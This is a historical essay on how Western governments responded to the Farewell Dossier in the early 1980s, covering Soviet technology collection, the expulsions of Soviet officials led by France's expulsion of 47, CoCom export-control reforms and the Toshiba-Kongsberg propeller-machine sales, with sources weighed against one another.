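# Western countermeasures after the Farewell Dossier: expulsions, CoCom controls and Operation Exodus

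## What the Farewell dossier showed and how governments responded

The Farewell dossier is a set of KGB documents that Vladimir Vetrov, a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell, passed to French counterintelligence in 1981 and early 1982. The documents described how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology for its armed forces and named many of the officers who obtained it. In the two years that followed, Western governments expelled Soviet officials and tightened the export controls they shared through CoCom, the committee that agreed what to withhold from communist states. Its members were Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland and Spain, though Spain joined later. Western governments also policed shipments more closely, in the United States through a Customs Service programme called Operation Exodus.

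Accounts differ on how much of this resulted from Vetrov's material. Gus Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets*, credited Vetrov with a "forceful and effective NATO effort" to protect technology. Weiss served on the staff of the US National Security Council and helped design the American response, so he was not a neutral source. The dates support his account for only some of the measures.

### Vetrov and his documents

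Vetrov, an engineer by training, worked in Paris from 1965 to 1970, where his job was to buy or steal technology useful to the Soviet military. He then returned to Moscow and worked in Directorate T, the KGB branch that collected scientific and technical information. Its officers abroad were called Line X. Vetrov evaluated what they sent home, so he saw material from around the world rather than from a single embassy.

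Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, traces the French connection to Jacques Prévost, an electronics executive who had once helped Vetrov hide a drunken car crash from Soviet officials. In 1980 Vetrov contacted Prévost again and offered to spy for the DST, the French counterintelligence service, without asking for money. His motive seems to have been frustration with the Soviet system, perhaps along with resentment over his stalled career.

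Vetrov supplied about 4,000 documents by Weiss's count, though Oleson writes of 4,000 pages. They included summary reports on what Directorate T had sought, what it had obtained and what it still lacked. He also named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations abroad and provided over 100 leads to people they had recruited.

### From a ministry's request to a theft

The Pentagon white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) is the fullest public description of the Soviet system. A US National Academies panel that reviewed export controls in 1987 identified it as the unclassified account of what the Farewell papers contained. The panel's own assessment is in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*.

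Requests for Western technology came from the design bureaus of twelve industrial ministries. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, whose members were the top executives of the defence industries, compiled them into a list of collection requirements. Each entry listed the item, the ministry that wanted it, its priority, the spending limit and the agencies responsible for getting it. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this, roughly $1.4 billion at 1980 purchasing power. It divided the work among the KGB, the GRU (Soviet military intelligence), at least four other Soviet bodies and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. In the early 1980s, for instance, the electronics ministry requested an American machine for testing semiconductor memories. The order went to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied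 its design, saving several hundred man-years of development.

The collectors' acquisitions passed through a technical centre in the State Committee for Science and Technology. A declassified US intelligence study released by the National Archives describes the centre as the clearing house for both requirements and results. Each ministry assessed the material it received, and the VPK reported the totals each year to the head of government and the Communist Party's Central Committee.

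Vetrov's lists of names covered only Line X, which was one part of this apparatus. According to the Pentagon paper, Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had some 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom had scientific collection among their duties. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB did for five important defence ministries.

The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services together ran a trade diversion programme, separate from the VPK's list. The VPK mostly wanted single examples to study and copy, while the trade programme bought manufacturing and test equipment in quantity for direct use on production lines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense regarded the VPK's programme mainly as a problem for counterintelligence and industrial security, and trade diversion mainly as one for export control.

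### How much the collectors obtained

The National Academies panel reports that collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements during the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980, about half the total. The Pentagon paper gives the same count, but adds that in any one year collectors met only about a third of the list, wholly or in part. The two shares are probably compatible, because unmet requirements stayed on the list and an item that nobody could get in 1977 might still be obtained in 1979.

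Weiss gives a higher figure, reporting that Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. He counted only the work that Moscow assigned to this one arm of the KGB, while the panel counted everything the VPK asked of all its collectors, including trade officials and travelling academics. Line X could therefore have had a high success rate even if the system as a whole had a middling one. The "60 to 70 percent" in both official accounts is a different measure, the share of the satisfied requirements for which the Soviet and East European intelligence services were responsible.

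All these numbers come from Soviet officials' reports on their own work, and the panel warned that these officials may have had an interest in inflating them. A satisfied requirement is also weak evidence of military benefit. Over the five years the collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 technical documents. About half the hardware and a fifth of the documents went into improving military equipment. Roughly 90 per cent of the documents gathered in a typical year were unclassified. The Soviet evaluators rated only 5 to 10 per cent of the satisfied requirements as most significant, and the intelligence services accounted for about nine-tenths of those.

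### Espionage, diversion and legal sale

The National Academies panel sorted the losses into three channels: espionage, diversion and legal sale. It defined espionage as the theft of classified information or of items directly relevant to military systems. Diversion is the illegal shipment of controlled but unclassified goods to a user the exporting government has not approved. Most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A diverter may smuggle them directly to the Soviet bloc or send them through a series of re-exports in third countries. Legal sale covers open trade with the bloc, usually under licence, and re-exports from countries that impose no controls.

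Soviet buyers could turn to illegal channels when legal ones closed. Before 1980 the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, which Western governments did not then control. After they restricted sales, Soviet buyers continued to obtain it through diversion. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology called on the intelligence services when it could not obtain a technology openly or legally.

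The panel judged espionage the most significant of the channels, but found that export controls do little to deter or prevent it because spies bypass the licensing system. It therefore held that Soviet success at espionage could not justify tighter controls on dual-use goods. By this reasoning, some of the most alarming losses justified expulsions and better security at defence contractors. For example, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their radar and aviation industries some five years, but a longer CoCom list would not have kept those documents in the West.

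The ranking is uncertain because the panel did not examine espionage in detail and conceded that the few known cases of espionage and diversion might not be representative. It is also uncertain because the channels overlapped in practice. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the VPK and trade diversion programmes sometimes sought the same products and sometimes used the same Soviet officers, so expelling a Line X officer could disrupt smuggling as well as spying.

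### Which responses came from the dossier

The order of events does not fully fit the claim in the Pentagon's 1985 paper that identifying the Soviet programme led the West to do more in both counterintelligence and export control.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1980 | After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposes a no-exceptions policy to CoCom |
| Spring 1981 | Vetrov begins passing documents to the DST |
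| Early July 1981 | The US National Security Council debates CoCom controls |
| Later in July 1981 | President Mitterrand tells President Reagan about Vetrov at the Ottawa summit |
| October 1981 | The US Customs Service starts Operation Exodus |
| October–November 1981 | Weiss reads the Farewell material |
| December 1981 | The Polish government imposes martial law |
| January 1982 | CoCom members hold a high-level meeting |
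| February 1982 | Soviet police arrest Vetrov |
| 17 January 1983 | Reagan approves the directive NSDD-75 |
| 5 April 1983 | France expels 47 Soviet officials |

The United States was pressing its CoCom allies for tighter controls well before it knew of Vetrov. According to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, written for an interagency group on economic policy, the United States proposed in March 1980 that CoCom stop granting exceptions, which were unanimous permissions to sell a listed item to a controlled destination. The proposal had escape clauses, including one for goods that protected Western access to vital commodities.

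The Reagan administration returned to the subject before the Ottawa summit. In *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Richard Allen, the national security adviser, tells Reagan that he needs decisions on East-West trade, including CoCom controls, in time to inform the allies at Ottawa. The council was still working to that deadline on 9 July, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes for that day. Some people at the CIA may have known of the French source by then, since Oleson reports that the agency lent the DST a camera pen for Vetrov. But he and Weiss both say the documents were delivered after the summit.

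The public case for tighter controls also rested on other grounds. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 1981 that a policy review under way might lead to stricter controls. The CoCom meeting of January 1982 came six months after Mitterrand's disclosure, but only a month after martial law was declared in Poland. Lord Trefgarne, answering for the British government in Hansard (1982), reported "unanimous agreement on the steps to be taken" but did not describe them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), written for Congress, attributed the new mood to the Soviet military buildup, Afghanistan, Poland and the election of a strongly anti-communist president. It was written two years before the French press reported the Farewell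 case, so its omission of Vetrov proves little. Still, the causes it listed were real, and most predated the dossier.

It is harder to tell whether the dossier prompted Exodus. Washington had the French material from the summer of 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), but only a handful of officials could read it. Weiss, who had worried about technology loss for a decade and was an obvious reader, did not see it until October or November, about when Customs was starting work. A tip from one of the few earlier readers may have prompted the operation. It is more likely that Exodus grew out of the same concern that was driving the CoCom proposals, and that the dossier later gave its supporters better evidence.

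The argument inside Washington continued despite that evidence. The magazine reports that the FBI thought others were overstating the losses, while the CIA feared its own people would lose access in Moscow if the United States expelled Soviet visitors. Technology experts in the Pentagon objected that new curbs would slow American research. Steve Bryen, who ran technology security there, recalled, "It was a very hard case to make at the Pentagon."

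Vetrov's influence on NSDD-75, the directive that set out Reagan's Soviet policy, is harder to judge, but his documents probably strengthened an emphasis on technology loss that would have been there without them. The directive, *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), called for tighter controls on dual-use technology, additions to the CoCom list, common licensing procedures and much better enforcement across borders. Weiss wrote that Vetrov's reports moved the drafters to stress technology loss. The text does not mention Farewell, but it would be unlikely to name so closely held a source. The directive's other origins are a better reason for doubt. The Office of the Historian traces it to a full review of policy toward the Soviet Union that Reagan ordered in the summer of 1982, with Richard Pipes, a historian on the National Security Council staff, as drafter. Its trade passage builds on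 an allied agreement of November 1982, which followed a bitter quarrel over equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline.

The covert American programme, by contrast, depended on him. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States use Line X's shopping list to feed it products designed to fail. By Weiss's account, doctored chips, turbines and plans reached Soviet factories. Oleson notes that the evidence for the most famous alleged result, a huge pipeline explosion, is thin. The programme makes the open measures harder to judge, because a Soviet plant that fell behind may have lacked Western equipment or installed sabotaged equipment. It also gave Washington a reason to leave Line X in place for a while.

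The dossier also supplied the names used in the expulsions. Weiss writes that Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief NATO governments on Line X, and that expulsions followed, but France waited until April 1983 to expel Soviet officials. Acting earlier could have alerted the KGB to a leak in Directorate T while Vetrov was still supplying documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates Vetrov's arrest, for stabbing his mistress and killing a passer-by, to November 1982. But Oleson writes that Vetrov missed a meeting with his French contact in February 1982, and Weiss places the stabbing at about the time Weiss himself spoke with Casey. If France lost contact with Vetrov in February, it had been without its source for more than a year when it acted.

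## Did the expulsions break the Soviet collection network?

Gus Weiss made the strongest claim that the expulsions worked. He wrote that after the CIA briefed NATO governments on Line X, those governments expelled or compromised some 200 Soviet officers, along with the agents who supplied them. He called this "the collapse of Line X operations in Europe" and wrote that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover".

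Weiss was judging a policy he had helped make, and his article does not name the officers or the countries that acted. Other evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the expulsions badly hurt Soviet intelligence in France for at least two years. But the KGB later rebuilt its technology collection in Europe, and little evidence links most of the expulsions outside France to Vetrov.

### How an expulsion disrupts collection

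Most Soviet intelligence officers abroad worked under cover as diplomats, trade officials or journalists. A host government cannot prosecute a diplomat for spying, so it can only declare him persona non grata and send him home. Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, divides the threat from an intelligence service into intent, capability and opportunity, and argues that expulsion mainly reduces opportunity. The expelled officer can no longer meet the agents he was running, and a smaller embassy has fewer people to take them over. The United States expelled a large group of Soviet officials in 1986. American officials quoted in *Soviets' Spy Network Damaged, U.S. Believes* expected Soviet intelligence to promote less experienced officers, who would have to both manage operations and meet agents.

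Host governments could also make replacement harder. Britain limited the number of Soviet posts in London. It usually lowered the limit when it expelled someone for spying, to judge from Bone's *Expulsion of Soviet Intelligence Officers* (1983), a Foreign Office letter to Downing Street. A replacement who did get in could be suspected because of his predecessor. Vasily Ionov, of the Soviet trade delegation in London, drew suspicion partly because he had succeeded a known GRU officer, according to Fall's *Expulsion of Soviet Intelligence Officer* (1983), another letter to Downing Street. By December 1983 a growing number of countries were refusing visas to Soviets whom other states had expelled, according to the CIA's *Talking Points Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*.

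However, a government that expels an officer loses someone it has already identified. Its counterintelligence service must then work out which of the new arrivals is the replacement, and Moscow may expel some of that government's people in return. Riehle describes how Denmark weighed these drawbacks in 1985, after Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB's chief in London, defected to Britain. The Danish security service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers from Copenhagen. The government let them stay because the justice minister thought it wiser to watch and obstruct officers it already knew.

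### France in April 1983

On 5 April 1983 France ordered out 45 Soviet diplomatic and military officials and two correspondents. The Interior Ministry accused them of "a systematic search on French territory for technological and scientific information", particularly on military subjects. The US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987) quotes this accusation and adds that Western intelligence agencies knew all 47 were KGB or GRU. They included the Paris bureau chief of the Tass news agency and Nikolai Chetverikov, the third-ranking man at the embassy and reportedly the head of the KGB in France. The French government published no evidence against them.

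The ministry counted 2,406 Soviet residents in France at the beginning of 1982, about 1,400 more than ten years earlier. Some 700 of them were believed to hold official passports, and French counterintelligence officials told news agencies that about a third of these were professional intelligence officers. The 47 expelled were therefore about a fifth of roughly 230 officers. Their removal probably did more damage than losing a random fifth would have, because France could choose whom to expel and the KGB's chief in France was among them. Even so, about 180 officers remained, according to the French figures.

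Vetrov probably confirmed and extended a list of Soviet intelligence officers that the DST already had. Accounts of the case usually credit him with the names. The Independent, in an article on a film about the affair, described the 47 as spies whom Farewell had identified, and Riehle also traces the names to his documents. But the Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases* describes a DST report, leaked to *Libération*, that named 30 Soviet envoys as KGB or GRU officers. The DST drafted it in 1980, before Vetrov had supplied anything, though it updated the report regularly and may have added names from his material. Vetrov's lists covered Line X, so the names of any GRU officers among the 47 probably came from other sources.

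If so, France had known for years whom it might expel and had chosen not to. Jean Rochet, a former head of French counterintelligence, had accused the Foreign Ministry of deliberately overlooking Soviet spying. Vetrov gave the government a stronger reason to act but also, while he was still in place, a reason to wait. Oleson records similar caution in Washington, where the argument for expelling Soviet officers was conditional on the United States first learning who their sources were.

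The loss of Vetrov removed that constraint, but it does not explain why France chose April. If his last contact was in February 1982, the gap between his loss and the expulsions was a year or more. It may have been shorter, because the State Department's note cites a press report that he delivered documents until that autumn. Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials* reported that Mitterrand had held an Interior Ministry report on Soviet espionage for more than three months before he acted.

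Noland (1983), reporting from Paris that week, described the explanations then circulating for the expulsions. Two weeks earlier, police had arrested Patrick Guerrier, a 25-year-old accused of giving the KGB photocopied documents from an industrial research centre. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had recently expelled smaller numbers of Soviets. Mitterrand also had domestic reasons, since his party had lost ground in local elections, he had devalued the franc, and the National Assembly began debating an unpopular austerity programme the day after the Soviets flew home. Expelling them also showed Washington that the four Communists in his government did not constrain him. Noland's sources did not know about Vetrov and were guessing, but any of these pressures could have determined the timing.

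Some later accounts add that the bugging of the French embassy in Moscow hastened the decision. The bugging itself is well documented. Dobbs (1985), in *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, reported that the magazine *Le Point* had published a message of 11 January 1983 in which the embassy told Paris it had found bugs in all its teleprinters. The machines dated from late 1976 and early 1977, so the KGB could have read the embassy's secret traffic for more than five years. The discovery may well have angered Mitterrand, but Dobbs's account connects it to the expulsions only by date. The Interior Ministry's report reached Mitterrand at about the same time, so the timing fits either cause.

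### Why Moscow did not retaliate against France

The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported that Tass called the expulsions "absolutely arbitrary" and that foreign diplomats in Moscow expected the Soviet government to expel some French officials soon. The Soviet government expelled none. Time reported in 1986 that the Kremlin had usually responded to such expulsions with restraint until its row with Britain in September 1985, when each country expelled 31 of the other's representatives.

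Moscow did not always show restraint in 1983, however. Britain expelled three Soviet officers on 31 March, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry responded on 8 April by expelling the assistant air attaché at the British embassy and the *Financial Times* correspondent. Moscow did this in the same week that it chose not to retaliate for France's 47 expulsions.

According to one story, French officials headed off retaliation by showing Soviet diplomats one of Vetrov's documents. The journalist Thierry Wolton wrote in a book on the KGB in France that the spy's revelations enabled France to expel the 47 without reprisal, according to The Washington Times' *KGB mole aided Paris, book says* (1986). His claim is consistent with such a meeting but does not establish that one took place. Moscow also had a political motive for restraint. Relations with Paris were already strained, the French Communists were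 still in the governing coalition, and diplomats in Moscow thought the Soviet government might want to limit the damage. Whatever protected France in 1983 no longer did by February 1986. Bernstein (1986) reported in *France Expels 4 Russians and Moscow Retaliates* that Moscow ordered out four French envoys within hours of France's announcement that it was expelling four Russians.

### Expulsions in other countries

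The State Department counted 49 publicly announced expulsions of Soviet officials worldwide in 1982, 135 in 1983 and 19 in 1984. For Europe alone the figures were 23, 82 and 16. The true numbers were higher, since many governments expelled people quietly.

Three countries account for 83 of the 135 expulsions in 1983, so the rise from 49 in 1982 is weaker evidence of a coordinated Western response than it first appears. France expelled 47, and Iran and Bangladesh expelled 18 each, both on charges of interfering in their internal affairs. Riehle connects the Iranian case to a different KGB defector, Vladimir Kuzichkin, and Bangladesh acted the day after violent street clashes. In the 1982 total, 17 came from a single cut in the size of the Soviet mission in Costa Rica. Without these cases, expulsions still rose from 32 to 52, but this is a much smaller increase than the one in the overall totals.

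The State Department's note mentions Vetrov in a footnote on KGB activity in France but does not attribute any of the cases below to him. The descriptions of the cases come from the note, except for some details of the British cases, which come from the Foreign Office letters.

| Country | Case | Does a source link it to Vetrov? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | May 1983: expelled Yevgeny Mikhailov, head of the Belgian-Soviet computer company Elorg, for seeking classified industrial and military information | Riehle links Belgium's expulsions in general |
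| Denmark | February 1983: expelled an embassy first secretary who had collected secrets on military technology. May 1984: expelled two trade engineers who had tried to buy embargoed electronics | No |
| West Germany | February 1983: arrested a trade official trying to buy documents on NATO coding machines. May 1983: four officials reportedly went home after a magazine named them, including a GRU officer who had sought data from electronics firms | Riehle links expulsions after April |
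| Japan | June 1983: expelled Arkady Vinogradov, who had offered a computer executive money to set up a front company for illegal technology transfers | Riehle links Japan's expulsions in general |
| Britain | March 1983: expelled an assistant air attaché and a journalist, and barred a diplomat who was abroad. September 1983: expelled Ionov, the GRU officer in the trade delegation | No |

Riehle's link between the French names and the allied expulsions deserves caution. He writes that France shared its names with allies and that nine countries then expelled nearly 150 officers within weeks: Austria, Australia, Belgium, Italy, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and West Germany. He cites Weiss, whose article has no such list. The State Department's partial list of cases has only about 30 Soviets leaving those countries in all of 1983, some of them before France acted, and none leaving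 Austria. Unpublicized expulsions could explain part of the difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

The figure of 150 is probably the world total, described differently. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) gave an earlier State Department count of 147 for the year, including the Iranian and Bangladeshi cases, and the CIA's talking points put the number at "close to 150". Dobbs reported that *Le Point* credited Vetrov with 148 expulsions worldwide. If that is the same total, it includes cases that had nothing to do with him.

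Some of the remaining cases may also have drawn on the dossier. Governments rarely explain how they identified a spy, and Weiss gives a first-hand account of the CIA taking Vetrov's information to Europe. But these governments also had other sources. In Japan, the KGB defector Stanislav Levchenko had been naming Soviet contacts, and the CIA sent him to brief friendly governments around the world. In Denmark, the security service had watched the two engineers for some time before it acted.

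The British letters show one government's reasons in unusual detail. Neither mentions Vetrov in the parts that are public, but the government has withheld part of Fall's letter on Ionov, so a link is possible. The public part cites Ionov's contacts with GRU officers, his efforts to evade surveillance, and British and American concern about technology transfer. Bone's letter concerns Britain's reply to Moscow's retaliation of 8 April. The foreign secretary, Francis Pym, decided to expel a labour attaché believed to be a KGB officer and to say openly that this was a response. He did not think Britain could credibly claim to have discovered new spying in the two weeks since its first expulsions. By the end of the year the CIA had concluded that weak Soviet retaliation was encouraging other states to expel Soviet officials, so France's expulsions may have influenced other governments as much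 as the names France supplied.

### Setback or collapse?

NATO (1985) gave a more measured verdict than Weiss in a secret report on hostile intelligence services. It cited France as a good example of what a well-timed mass expulsion could do. Two years later, the Soviet services there were "trying hard to recoup the losses" and behaving very cautiously. NATO had less reason than Weiss to exaggerate in a classified assessment, so its account is good evidence of lasting damage in one country, though it also implies that the Soviet services were still at work there. NATO also found that science and technology remained the main aim of Soviet bloc intelligence, and that the staff of Soviet missions in the United States had grown by 232 in about a year, to 1,410. Roughly 35 per cent of them were known or suspected intelligence officers or their helpers.

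Later evidence contradicts the claim that Line X never recovered. Riehle repeats Weiss's account of a collapse but adds that two KGB technology officers who defected in 1991, Sergey Illarionov in Italy and Vladimir Konoplev in Belgium, revealed that the KGB had replaced the expelled officers and rebuilt the effort. Konoplev's information led Belgium to expel officers who had handled an agent recruited as early as 1967, whose relationship with the KGB had outlasted the earlier expulsions. Expelled officers could also return to work. Yuri Churyanov, one of the 47 France expelled, was serving in Zaire when it expelled him in 1987. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin said that some expelled officers moved to East Berlin, from which they could travel to West Germany.

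The GRU also limited what expelling Line X could achieve. Weiss conceded that some GRU officers escaped exposure, and the GRU was the larger supplier to several defence ministries. Expulsions for technology espionage also continued. In 1986 Italy expelled two Soviets and Sweden one for industrial espionage, and Switzerland expelled an official who had sought information on computer research. These cases show that collection continued, but not that it was as productive as before, and some of the expulsions may reflect better policing.

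CF2R's *La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009), from a French centre for intelligence research, made a broader objection, complaining of the extravagant praise for the DST's operation that a forthcoming film had prompted. Il Sussidiario's *Guerra fredda/ Operazione Farewell*, a similarly sceptical Italian article, accepts that the affair dismantled Soviet networks in France but argues that its consequences were more political than operational, because it preserved American trust in a French government with Communist ministers. It also reports that former Soviet intelligence officers dismiss the affair as the work of amateurs, though they have as much reason to minimise the damage as Weiss had to exaggerate it.

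Even the number of officers Vetrov identified is uncertain. Weiss gives more than 200 from Line X, Oleson gives 250, and Il Sussidiario gives more than 400 from the Soviet services generally. Since Directorate T had nearly 300 officers abroad, either of the lower figures would cover most of Line X. If the highest figure is right, it must include headquarters staff or officers of other services. None of these figures counts expulsions. European governments publicly expelled 82 Soviets across all services in 1983, so most of the 200 in Weiss's claim must have left quietly, left in other years or been merely "compromised". Weiss may have treated everyone on Vetrov's list as compromised, which would explain why Weiss's two figures are close.

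Soviet records could settle much of this. KGB staffing files would show how many Line X posts in Europe stood empty after April 1983 and for how long, and agent files would show how many sources lost contact for good. The VPK's annual reports would be the most useful, because they recorded how many requirements each collector met. If Line X collapsed, these reports should show its results falling sharply from 1983 and staying low through the decade. The whole network broke only if the GRU and the East European services failed to make up the difference.

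## Did tighter CoCom controls keep technology from the Soviet military?

Expulsions removed only the officers a host government had identified, while export controls applied to any buyer, including the GRU, the East European services and Soviet trade officials working through middlemen. When CoCom's members refused to license a machine, a Soviet collector had to steal it, smuggle it or find a seller willing to lie about it.

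Tighter controls probably made it slower and more expensive for Soviet weapons makers to acquire Western technology, but there is no good evidence of how much the controls reduced the amount of controlled technology that reached them. About 70 per cent of what the weapons makers acquired was export-controlled both before and after the tightening. This is the main statistic on the question, but it does not show whether the amount fell.

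### How CoCom worked

Western governments set up CoCom in 1949 as an informal arrangement without a treaty. Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods (the International List).

A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed a license from its own government, which could approve the least sensitive items by itself. For other items, a government that supported the sale had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could block. Any member could also block a proposal to add a product to the lists or remove one.

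CoCom had no power to punish a member that enforced the rules badly. *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Geran and Weinrod, 1983), listed this among CoCom's main weaknesses. It also noted that CoCom had a full-time staff of only ten to fifteen people in a makeshift office.

Exceptions had weakened the embargo further. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) reports thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States requested more than any other member. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

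### What changed between 1980 and 1985

After the invasion of Afghanistan, the other CoCom members accepted the American proposal to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union. The wider reforms came from three high-level meetings. The 1987 National Academies panel described them in its chapter on CoCom, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

| Meeting | Main results |
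|---|---|
| January 1982 | Members begin a full review of the International List and call for national controls of "equal effectiveness", including measures against re-export |
| April 1983 | Members work on the details and on the Paris office's shortages of staff, space and equipment |
| February 1985 | Members ratify the list review, agree to review the list continuously, and take up diversion in transit and the export of know-how |

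The January 1982 CoCom meeting was the first at ministerial level in 25 years. According to the National Academies panel, Reagan persuaded the allies at the Ottawa summit in July 1981 to hold it. They agreed before martial law in Poland and before Washington received Vetrov's documents, though Mitterrand's disclosure at the same summit may have helped Reagan's case.

CoCom's list review added certain machine tools, dry docks, robotics, superalloys, software, telephone switching equipment and equipment for making semiconductors to the controlled items. Members also ended a ten-year argument about computers by agreeing to lift controls on the less powerful machines and keep them on the rest.

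They also created a group of military experts, most of them from defence ministries, to judge how useful particular technologies would be to the Soviet armed forces. The group met separately from CoCom and reported to the member governments. It was needed because some smaller governments had been relying on advisers from industry, whom other members suspected of passing on commercial intelligence.

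### How far should the controls reach?

American officials generally wanted a longer list than their allies did. Geran and Weinrod wanted CoCom to stop making exceptions for commercial reasons and to consider common penalties for violators. They also proposed that one country should no longer be able to block an addition to the list, though removals would still require unanimity.

The National Academies panel instead recommended keeping the unanimity rule for adding items to the control list, since every member had to believe in a new control, and relaxing it for removing them. Under the existing rule, one member's objection to a removal could force the others to keep a control they thought pointless, and they might then enforce it laxly. Officials in Europe and Asia told the panel that the list was already longer than CoCom could enforce.

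European governments also objected to the cost and to the reach of American law. *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports* (Drozdiak, 1984) quoted West Germany's economics minister, Martin Bangemann, as saying his government "will not tolerate" further tightening. West European exports to the Soviet bloc had risen by 7 per cent in 1983, while American and Japanese exports had fallen. With unemployment high, European governments wanted those markets, and they argued that trade encouraged Soviet cooperation on arms control.

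The Europeans objected most sharply to American claims to control goods after they had left the United States. A European firm could need Washington's permission to re-export an American product even when its own government had approved the sale. The Reagan administration was also seeking power to bar foreign violators from the American market. The National Academies panel largely agreed with the Europeans on re-exports. It found that foreign firms often ignored the American rules and that the allies saw the rules as a sign of mistrust.

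In a July 1984 compromise, CoCom's members agreed to stop selling advanced telephone systems to the Soviet bloc until at least 1988. Drozdiak reported that the British firms Plessey and GEC soon withdrew bids for networks in Bulgaria. In return for the telephone ban, the United States accepted France's argument that Western firms should be free to sell a product once a newer generation was on the market. Washington had wanted to control products until the Soviet Union could make them. The members lifted controls on common eight-bit microprocessors but kept the embargo on 16-bit and 32-bit ones.

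The National Academies panel judged the reformed CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". It based this verdict on the updated list and most members' commitment to follow it, not on a measure of what the Soviet military had failed to get. In its chapter on the intelligence evidence, the panel wrote that it was too early to assess the effect of the new controls.

### Why third countries were the weakest link

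CoCom's rules were strictest for direct sales to the Soviet bloc, but a Soviet buyer could have a firm in a neutral country order a machine. A CoCom government would normally license such a sale, sometimes after the neutral country's government had certified that the machine would not go on to the bloc. Once the machine arrived, the exporting government had little control over where it went next. In 1983 a smuggler used this kind of route to divert American VAX computers through South Africa.

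The National Academies panel called the monitoring of these exports "the weakest link in the multilateral system". Few CoCom members investigated buyers before granting a licence or checked on the goods afterwards. Few kept a formal blacklist of known diverters, and members asked only a handful of countries outside CoCom for import certificates.

Cooperation from countries outside CoCom was also uneven. CoCom reviewed about twenty of them. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria applied some controls, while Singapore, Malaysia and India applied few or none. Even governments that agreed to stop re-exports of CoCom-controlled goods mostly refused to restrict similar products made by their own firms, and these products were growing in number.

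Pressure could work on individual countries. Geran and Weinrod describe how American officials held up approval of a semiconductor plant that Austria wanted, after which the Austrian government agreed to tighten its controls. But people diverting technology could move to another country, and Washington could not use a factory as leverage in every country.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

In the most notorious breach of the decade, firms in Japan and Norway, both CoCom members, sold the Soviet Union equipment for making submarine propellers. They did not route the equipment through a third country, and their own governments approved the exports.

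King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two sales of milling machines to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links. Tekmashimport approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading company. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, moving its cutting tools along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computers and software that controlled them. A second deal, in April 1983, covered four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

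CoCom prohibited selling machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the first machines were a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its equipment would control less capable machines. The machines shipped in 1983 were described as drilling machines. All the machines were installed at a Leningrad factory that made naval propellers.

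The case is a fair test of the early reforms. The first deal came before the January 1982 meeting, but the second came more than a year later, in the same month as the second high-level meeting. The machines were already on the control list, so a longer list would not have helped. The licensing officials needed enough technical skill, or enough suspicion, to check what the exporters told them. It is unclear what exposed the sales. In one account, an employee of the Japanese trading company reported them to CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines were becoming quieter.

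The military damage is also disputed. A smoother propeller makes less noise, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that the new propellers substantially reduced America's ability to detect and track Soviet submarines. According to King's College London, estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. This wide range suggests that nobody could measure the damage reliably.

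The Toshiba machines probably made Soviet submarines quieter, but it is hard to say by how much, partly because the Soviet navy had other help. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* reports that the American spy John Walker had told the KGB how easily the West could track Soviet submarines, which prompted the effort to quiet them. A Norwegian investigation also found that Japanese and European firms had been selling the Soviet Union prohibited equipment since the mid-1970s. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French firms were selling similar machines. The first two Toshiba machines were not in place until late 1983, so they could not have affected any submarine whose propellers were made before then.

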